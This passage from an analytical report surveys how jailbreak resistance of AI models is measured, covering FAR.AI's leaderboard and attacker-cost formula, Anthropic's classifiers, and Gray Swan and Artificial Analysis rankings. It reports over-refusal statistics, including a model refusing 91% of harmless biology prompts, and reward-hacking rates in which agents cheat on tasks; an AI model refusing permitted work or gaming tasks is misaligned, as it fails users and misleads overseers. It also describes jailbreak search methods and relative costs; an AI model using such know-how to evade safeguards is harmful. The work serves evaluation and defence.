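An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, so the 8% response rate does not mean that American models are safe from 92% of attackers. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 57% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A model with a low response rate can still have a universal jailbreak, and UK AISI's red-teamers, who could keep adapting their attacks, eventually broke every system they tested.

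The comparison is also specific to DeepSeek and should not be generalized to other Chinese developers. In the HarmBench results that the Future of Life Institute used for its 2026 index, DeepSeek's model was well behind OpenAI's, but Alibaba Cloud's matched OpenAI's, and the weakest model came from the French company Mistral.

Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, releasing a safer version would not fix the copies already in use. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

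CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. Besides testing security, its evaluation compared the cost of DeepSeek's best system with that of an American model, and found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points four times more often than the American ones. CAISI's interest is a reason to run the same test on more developers, including American companies with weaker safeguards. It doesn't justify dismissing the jailbreak figures, which other researchers could check with similar prompts on the downloadable models.

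### Access on the developers' terms

CAISI could download DeepSeek's models without permission. To test an unreleased American model, it needs the developer's cooperation, as UK AISI usually does. OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to their models to researchers from both governments, who found many previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. The Trump administration later added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to its programme for access to unreleased models, Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*.

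Early access lets testers find a weakness before the public can exploit it, and gives the developer a chance to fix it. But the developer can decide which models to offer, for how long and with which safeguards in place, and can decline to take part if it expects an embarrassing result.

Companies that volunteer for testing probably take safeguards more seriously than those that don't. If UK AISI can break all of their systems, it could presumably break the others too, so selection makes that finding more convincing. But it could also make the progress in UK AISI's other main finding look faster than it is, because the companies that have improved the most have the least to fear from a test.

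Cooperation may also discourage testers from naming companies. UK AISI says its report is meant to illustrate broad trends, not to compare specific models or developers. Withholding names probably makes it easier for companies to keep sharing unreleased models, but customers cannot tell which systems took ten minutes to break and which took seven hours.

GAO avoided this dependence by testing covertly, and could see how the products responded when the companies did not know that the customer was an investigator. But it could not see the companies' internal records, which might have explained the deleted chats and shown whether the monitoring systems had raised an alarm before the plans were complete. Covert testers could get both kinds of evidence if companies had to show them the relevant logs afterwards.

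## FAR.AI's estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI attacks released models through the same paid interfaces that other customers use, so it needs no special access and can name the models it breaks. It estimates how much money an attacker would spend, whereas UK AISI measures how long experts take. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, compares four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The Claude and GPT models withstood the whole test. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for the other two, at an average cost of about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

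### How FAR.AI ran the test

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from research papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested two samples. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring combinations that tend to work.

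The researchers aimed these attacks at 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers narrowed the field in three stages, treating each domain separately:

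1. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that worked on at least 54 of them, or 75%, counted as a universal jailbreak.

An attack needs to pass in only one domain to count. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage should reject few universal jailbreaks.

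The conditions were nearly the same for all four models, except for the reasoning setting. Gemini and Grok ran at their highest setting throughout, while Claude and GPT ran at medium in the first stage and would have moved to high if any attack had survived. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting gave Claude and GPT no advantage. Cisco, which sells security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* that turning on reasoning in an older Grok model cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. A customer who runs one of these models at a lower reasoning setting may therefore get weaker protection than FAR.AI measured.

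### How the researchers identified harmful answers

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how many harmful details it contained from a checklist for that request. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. Simpler tests, such as checking whether an answer opens agreeably, no longer work well because a model can respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that OpenAI trains its models to do this.

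Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. The grader's labels matched theirs on 89% of the answers. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so FAR.AI probably undercounted the jailbreaks. The 89% figure is slightly too high because the researchers rechecked only the 84 answers on which the grader and the humans had disagreed. Agreement was 86% before the recheck.

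The grader missed a third of these answers in biology, where its errors matter most. If the errors were spread evenly, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't be spread that evenly, because the same grader confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier Grok model. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of the answers.

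Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the comparison between models. Their evidence covers only Gemini and Grok, because the 200 answers they checked from Claude and GPT models included no successful jailbreaks. Still, the grader would have to be far less accurate than it was to miss every one of hundreds of jailbreaks.

The grader did not check whether the answers were correct, and some jailbreaks make a model less capable. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve, so it would be unwise to rely on the loss for safety.

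### Results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

The gap between Grok and Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the share of random attacks that work are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini.

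Timm and colleagues say expert guidance found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search. That comparison understates the value of expertise, because the expert's pool of attacks was half the size of the random one. An expert-guided attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini. About three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok succeeded in at least one domain, so an attacker with similar experience would hardly need to search.

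FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for the two weak models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either method, but found some in each of the other four domains. UK AISI had seen a similar pattern. Gleave says this is because developers started with biology, their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year to refine. Gleave also says chemistry is harder to guard, because much of the sensitive knowledge about making chemical weapons has ordinary industrial uses. Google and SpaceXAI have evidently built strong safeguards for one domain, which suggests they could do so for others.

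FAR.AI also tested three earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Between the third, Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other domains stayed similar or rose.

When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT to one each, and Claude to none. Yet when asked to classify the questions, the models labelled all of them harmful, except one that Grok labelled safe.

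### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 figures come from simple division: what FAR.AI spent attacking the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Ten jailbreaks may also be ten versions of the same trick, which makes them harder to find than ten unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues therefore devised a second estimate:

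cost = c × [K₁ + s × (K − K₁)] × (N ÷ W) × R

- c is the average price of one attempt, based on what the developer charges for using the model.
- K₁ is the number of attempts in a quick screen, which is 8.
- K is the number of attempts needed to confirm that a jailbreak is reliable, which is 103. With that many, a jailbreak that works only 75% of the time has at most about a 5% chance of passing a strict statistical test, while one that works 85% of the time has about an 80% chance.
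- s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen.
- N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation.
- R is a correction for near-duplicates. It is 1 if the successful jailbreaks have nothing distinctive in common, and rises as they share more building blocks. Ten equally good copies of one jailbreak would give an R of 10.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 35 cents. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both steps, the attacker expects to test 50 candidates to find one that does, for $17.50. If the successful candidates overlap enough to make R equal to 3, the estimate rises to $52.50.

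These are the estimates for the two models that FAR.AI broke:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The dollar figures vary considerably with the method. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI used simple division to put the cost for Grok's cyber domain at $24. The formula gives $206 for the same domain, making it the most expensive of the four domains that FAR.AI broke. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would spend $954. The order of the models is more stable, with Grok the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting FAR.AI tried.

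FAR.AI's announcement also wrongly describes the $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain. The figure is the average price of an attack that worked in at least one domain, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

### What it means to find nothing

A test of 1,000 random attacks can miss a rare weakness. If none of the 1,000 succeeds, the Wilson method, which Timm and colleagues use for their intervals, puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4% (z² ÷ (n + z²), where n is 1,000 and z is 1.96). The random attacks came from a space of more than 100 million combinations, so the results for Claude and GPT are compatible with anywhere from zero to hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks in that space.

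The $14,000 figure comes from similar reasoning. When no candidate works, W is close to zero and the formula would give an almost infinite cost. The researchers instead set W to about 3, which gives $14,200. They chose 3 because if three or more successes were expected, a search would find none at most 5% of the time. The figure is a lower limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend.

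Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 limit for an attacker who screens candidates first and for one who doesn't. Under the formula, though, screening should make the search about 13 times cheaper against a model that resists nearly everything, because the attacker gives up on each failed candidate after 8 attempts instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the screen, the limit for the one who screens would be about $1,100. The limit is also the same for every model, including Grok in biology and Claude in every domain, although developers charge different prices. It therefore reflects the size of the test more than the strength of a particular model.

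This weakens FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI also claims that two models resisted attacks that broke the other two models hundreds of times, and that claim does not depend on the formula.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that prevent known or easily discovered jailbreaks, of the kinds FAR.AI tested, from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Based on the July results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

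FAR.AI designed the standard to identify developers that have not matched their competitors. A model that meets it may still be insecure, because FAR.AI left out many attacks and risks. Developers would find it hard to dismiss the standard as unrealistic, since the necessary defences are publicly described and several companies already use them. FAR.AI suggests that governments require AI systems to meet the standard before buying them, and use it to help decide which models need more testing.

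SaferAI's researchers found that none of the twelve companies they studied commits to a measurable level of jailbreak resistance. FAR.AI's test gives outsiders a number to check instead, but the test is lenient. A jailbreak that obtained help with 70% of the requests about chemical weapons would not count against a model, and neither would one that worked every time on only one dangerous question.

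Timm and colleagues recommend five measures to developers:

- monitor the model's reasoning;
- monitor its internal signals, which can be harder to fool than filters that read only text;
- use separate filters on inputs and outputs, and let them consider the whole conversation;
- train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's;
- test combinations of attacks, because a model that resists each one alone may fail when an attacker combines them.

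Gleave would monitor the model's reasoning if he could have only one layer of defense. He says a jailbroken model usually still writes about the harm it is about to do. His second choice is training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves the decision and gives the monitor more to read.

### How layers work together

Layers are most useful when they fail on different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

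In FAR.AI's tests without jailbreaks, companies differed widely in how they used the outermost layer, which blocks a request before the model starts to answer. Anthropic's layer blocked every harmful request in all five domains. OpenAI's blocked at least 80% in biology and cyber but no more than 20% elsewhere, and Google's blocked nearly everything in biology and almost nothing in the other domains. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the jailbreaks in chemistry, where OpenAI's outermost layer blocked under 3% of the plain requests, so most of that resistance must have come from its other layers. SpaceXAI's outermost layer blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, yet chemistry was the domain where the formula gave Grok its lowest estimated cost to jailbreak, so blocking plain requests doesn't guarantee protection against disguised ones.

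#### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented layers are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

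Its main weakness was that each filter checked only part of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with one that checks both together, which made the system more robust but used more compute. They then added a first filter that uses less compute, so that the combined filter had to check only suspicious exchanges. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks whether the topic is sensitive, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

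In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal computations as the model writes. The model has already done those computations, so the probe adds almost no computation of its own. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

| System | Computing cost of the filters, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
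|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Strong filters therefore no longer have to be expensive, at least for a company that controls its own model and can read its internal signals.

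The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the rate for separate filters, they would have expected to find about four. Even at that rate, there was a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. They found no jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in enough detail. They had not found one for the earlier two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

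Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier work well together because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Gleave warns that adding more probes can make errors less independent, because defenses that read the same internal signals may fail together. Both claims can be true, since a second probe may not add a new source of information as the first does.

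#### The cost to harmless users

The final system refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% for the older design, and both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxins, so the refusals probably fall mainly on biologists, chemists and students. Newer models may have wider margins too. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. He thinks developers can afford such margins in biology but not in cybersecurity, where they would block ordinary programming, which brings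 in much of the revenue.

FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure how often safeguards block harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report this rate alongside how well their safeguards resist attack. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores both together.

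### Stronger attackers and other models

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the model's behavior. These work better against well-defended models but cost more, because the attacker has to search again for each target. Cisco's results suggest how much a fixed test can miss. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2% of single-turn attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of multi-turn ones. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 3% to 25%. Amazon's three models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn ones.

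Even so, after a decade of doubting that anyone would solve this problem, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. A jailbroken model has to understand what the attacker wants and keep working on it through thousands of words, while several monitors check for signs of it. But he says a determined expert would still need only weeks to break Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

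The dollar figures, which FAR.AI points out are not market prices, cover the fees for using the model but not the labour of building FAR.AI's toolkit, the expertise to use it, or the accounts an attacker might lose. The $58 figure is probably too low for someone starting from nothing, but it is too high for someone who gets a working jailbreak from a friend. The estimates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a crime would cost.

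The leaderboard may also slightly overstate how well Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their classifiers, so Anthropic had a chance to fix weaknesses that FAR.AI's staff knew about. Other developers have had similar chances. Gleave says one company treats a serious jailbreak as an emergency, while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

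The leaderboard covers only four models, all closed, and attackers have many others to choose from. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of that model to write many of the harmful requests for the leaderboard. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, and plans to add such models to the leaderboard once it has worked out a fair standard for them. Until then, the cost of breaking Grok is a poor guide to the cheapest way to get dangerous help, because an attacker can download a less protected model for free. If Google and SpaceXAI matched their competitors' safeguards, their models would be safer, but some attackers would move to open-weight ones.

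FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July results, although the live leaderboard may have newer entries. By then, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Grok's changes between versions 4.3 and 4.5 show that July's results are a poor basis for predicting how well a model's successor will resist jailbreaks.

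## Public model rankings by Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis

On 1 December 2026, two companies launched public safety rankings that cover far more models than FAR.AI's leaderboard. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has results on how well 54 models resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. Artificial Analysis lists 56 models in its Safety Index, which also lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests.

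### How Gray Swan tests a model

Two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreaks, one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. Gray Swan writes the test questions and keeps them private to keep them out of training data. This is an advantage over public benchmarks like those in the Future of Life Institute's index, where a model may do well because its developer trained it on the questions. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are dangerous or the grading is fair.

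The attacks come from public contests. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 of them on a platform called Arena, where people try to break anonymous models for prize money. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million and collected 8.5 million conversations. Some attacks use a single message, and others build up over several.

Contestants can adjust an attack as they see how the model responds, which FAR.AI's test did not allow. An attack loses some of that advantage when Gray Swan reuses it on a newer model, because the contestant adapted it to a different model.

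The quality of the attacks also depends on who enters the contest. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the most skilled contestants lose interest, models could appear more robust without having improved.

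### Results for chemical and biological misuse

Gray Swan reported these results for three models in mid-November 2026. Each figure is the chance that an attacker breaks the safeguards in one attempt.

| Model | Developer | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% |

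An attempt on Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely to succeed as one on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as likely in biology. FAR.AI, which tested older models with a different method, had also found Google's safeguards weaker than OpenAI's.

All three models did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, whereas FAR.AI found biology the best defended domain. The assessments covered different models, but their definitions of a successful attack may explain more of the difference. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, while Gray Swan's rate includes every isolated break. A model could have no universal jailbreak in biology and still occasionally fail against many different attacks.

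### From one attempt to many

A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but like CAISI's 8% for American models, it grows when an attacker tries again. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and no attempt affected another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For chemical misuse, that gives:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
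| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | More than 99% |

Under these assumptions, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on Gemini and 49 on GPT. Either number of attempts could be made in an afternoon, so the difference between the models matters most for attackers who give up quickly.

Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can make success less likely than the table suggests. Suppose a model's average rate is 2% because it always answers 2% of the dangerous questions and never answers the rest. Someone who asks one of the other questions a hundred times will never get an answer. A filter that catches a trick once will also probably catch it again, and a developer that monitors accounts may suspend the attacker before the fiftieth attempt.

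Attackers learn from refusals and can change their approach. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works, so later attempts may succeed much more often than the first.

Success was uneven in Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November, so the average success rate doesn't describe a typical beginner or a skilled attacker. Gray Swan reported 4,508 red-teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, someone who made 100 would succeed at least once 94% of the time, and the average participant made more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have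 given up after a few messages, but skill and reusable attacks probably explain much of the difference too.

The contest also counts each message as an attempt, so an attacker who succeeds only on the tenth message of every conversation has a success rate of 10%. Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks include attacks that take several messages, so an attempt there may be a whole conversation. Contest and benchmark rates are therefore not directly comparable.

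Readers of the tracker also need to check how many attempts a figure covers. On the prompt injection benchmark, Faisal reports that attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts. If that is the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts, it corresponds to about 17% per attempt. Nemotron's defences would still be poor, but they would look much weaker to a reader who took 94.3% as the rate for a single attempt.

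### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Gray Swan's misuse rates measure only how often safeguards fail. Artificial Analysis wanted a score that also reflects whether a model remains useful, so it tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Its index combines four public evaluations, which it has adapted, with one of its own:

- FORTRESS, by the data company Scale AI, covers risks to national security and public safety.
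- CyberSecEval, which Meta first released in 2023, covers cybersecurity.
- OR-Bench covers over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests.
- Iris Safety is the other public evaluation.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test, checks whether refusals hold when a user applies common adversarial techniques.

The harms include offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. That makes refusals easier to grade, but a high score gives no information about the areas left out. The company plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks later. For now, the index is closer to a test of basic competence than to government testing, in which experts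 spend days on a single model.

### Why over-refusal has to count

If an index measured only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Developers would then have an incentive to make their models less useful, including to researchers who work to prevent those harms.

*RefusalBench*, a test of biological research prompts, identifies nine models that refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. These two models look almost the same on dangerous prompts alone, even though a biologist could work with Grok but would find Kimi nearly useless.

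*RefusalBench* ranks models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Grok 4.20 would score at least 92 points (95 − 3) and Kimi K2.6 at most 9 (100 − 91). A model that refused everything would score zero. However, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for later versions of Grok, so Grok's good result does not mean it is secure.

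Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on harmful tasks with the rate of compliance on harmless ones in what it calls a "refusal-weighted mean", giving refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. The choice of formula affects how much protection this gives against over-refusal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusals count for two thirds of the score:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted average | Youden's J |
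|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| Leaky but useful | 60% | 75% | 65 | 35 |
| Well calibrated | 95% | 90% | 93 | 85 |

With an ordinary weighted average, the model that refuses everything no longer ranks first, but it still ranks above the leaky one. A weighted harmonic mean, which is zero if either rate is zero, would rank the model that refuses everything last. Either ranking is defensible, since a government worried about weapons might prefer that model to the leaky one, while hardly any business would. It therefore helps to look at the two rates as well as the combined score.

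Results also depend on how an evaluator recognises a refusal. Stanford's version of *OR-Bench* uses one set of harmless but sensitive prompts and one set of toxic prompts, and it checks the answers for typical refusal phrases. This is cheap and gives the same result every time. But a model could avoid those phrases and still say nothing useful, and the method would count that as an answer. Stanford's page keeps the raw answers so that others can regrade them with an AI judge.

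### Refusals by the model and blocks by the interface

Artificial Analysis distinguishes between a model declining to answer and a filter in the provider's interface stopping the exchange, which users may not be able to tell apart. The difference hardly matters to someone trying to misuse the product, since both block the answer, but it can matter a lot to a company choosing a model. If the company runs the model somewhere else, the model's own refusals remain, but the provider's filters may not.

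The distinction also helps interpret high scores. Anthropic's outermost layer had a perfect result in FAR.AI's tests without jailbreaks, which is good evidence about the filter but no evidence about what the model would have done if the filter had missed something. Similarly, a low refusal rate for the model is not necessarily a weakness if the interface had already blocked the worst requests.

Open-weight models have no such interface when someone runs them privately. Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It reasons that a motivated attacker would do the same, which is plausible because an attacker has no reason to add a filter. A business that deploys the same model could add filters and get better protection than the test measured. The test may still underestimate how easily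 open-weight models can be misused, because an attacker could also retrain the model.

### Open-weight and closed models

Fredrikson told Kahn that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, open models from Chinese developers could often be broken within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day. Models still differed widely in the November 2026 contest. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% of the time against the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

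The gap comes partly from openness and partly from neglect. *Security Stress Test* reports that when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against that attack before releasing it.

The contrast is less clear when Gray Swan measures reward hacking, which means that an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, has open models "faring worst" in the headline. The four open-weight models did badly, cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of cases, but the figures in Faisal's report show two closed models doing worse:

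| Model or group | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The benchmark has only 25 scenarios, so the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to distinguish it from models with similar scores but narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok. A developer's filters against weapons advice do little to stop an agent from cheating, so closed models have less of an advantage on this benchmark.

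### How independent the rankings are

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says outside evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic wrote this for evaluators to whom it gives deep access, but it is a reasonable standard for public rankings too. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about the field's independence and the state of the science.

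Gray Swan does business with the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its October contest. Faisal reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. That keeps a developer from buying a particular test, but Gray Swan could still lose a customer over a harsh result. This concern is more serious if those few customers provide much of its income.

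Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter also has a direct tie to a developer. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that he had joined its board, and the next month that he would chair the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's models now have some of the best results on the tracker. The tie is not evidence that anyone changed a result, and FAR.AI also found an OpenAI model hard to break. But the private questions make Gray Swan's results difficult to reproduce, so readers have to rely on its integrity more than they would with a public test.

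Gray Swan also has its own product on the tracker. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after its line of hardened models. Gray Swan has an interest in showing that its product fixes a weakness the company itself measured.

Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of enterprise risks. It developed the list with Nvidia and Microsoft, and 24 other organisations, including Gray Swan and Scale AI, supported the work. Artificial Analysis says its industry partners identified the harms of most concern, so companies that sell models or security helped decide what the index measures. Several partners, such as Nvidia, Naver and Reflection, develop models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the partners.

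Scale AI's position is the most awkward because it owns FORTRESS and also trained Nvidia's Nemotron models to be safer. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes this training, which covered four of the risk areas that Nvidia and Microsoft had defined in October. Even if Scale AI kept the test questions out of the training data, it knows better than anyone what kind of request FORTRESS contains. A Nemotron model's score on FORTRESS is therefore weaker evidence than its score on someone else's test.

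Nvidia has ties to both rankings. It is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks, and it launched Model Risk Bench, a toolkit for finding and reducing model risks, on the day the rankings appeared. Two of the index's partners, Cisco and Goodfire, are involved in that project, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026). Yet both rankings include choices that work against Nvidia. Gray Swan named a Nemotron model the easiest to break in its November contest, and Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models like Nvidia's without the filters that would improve their scores.

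## Rating and reporting individual jailbreaks

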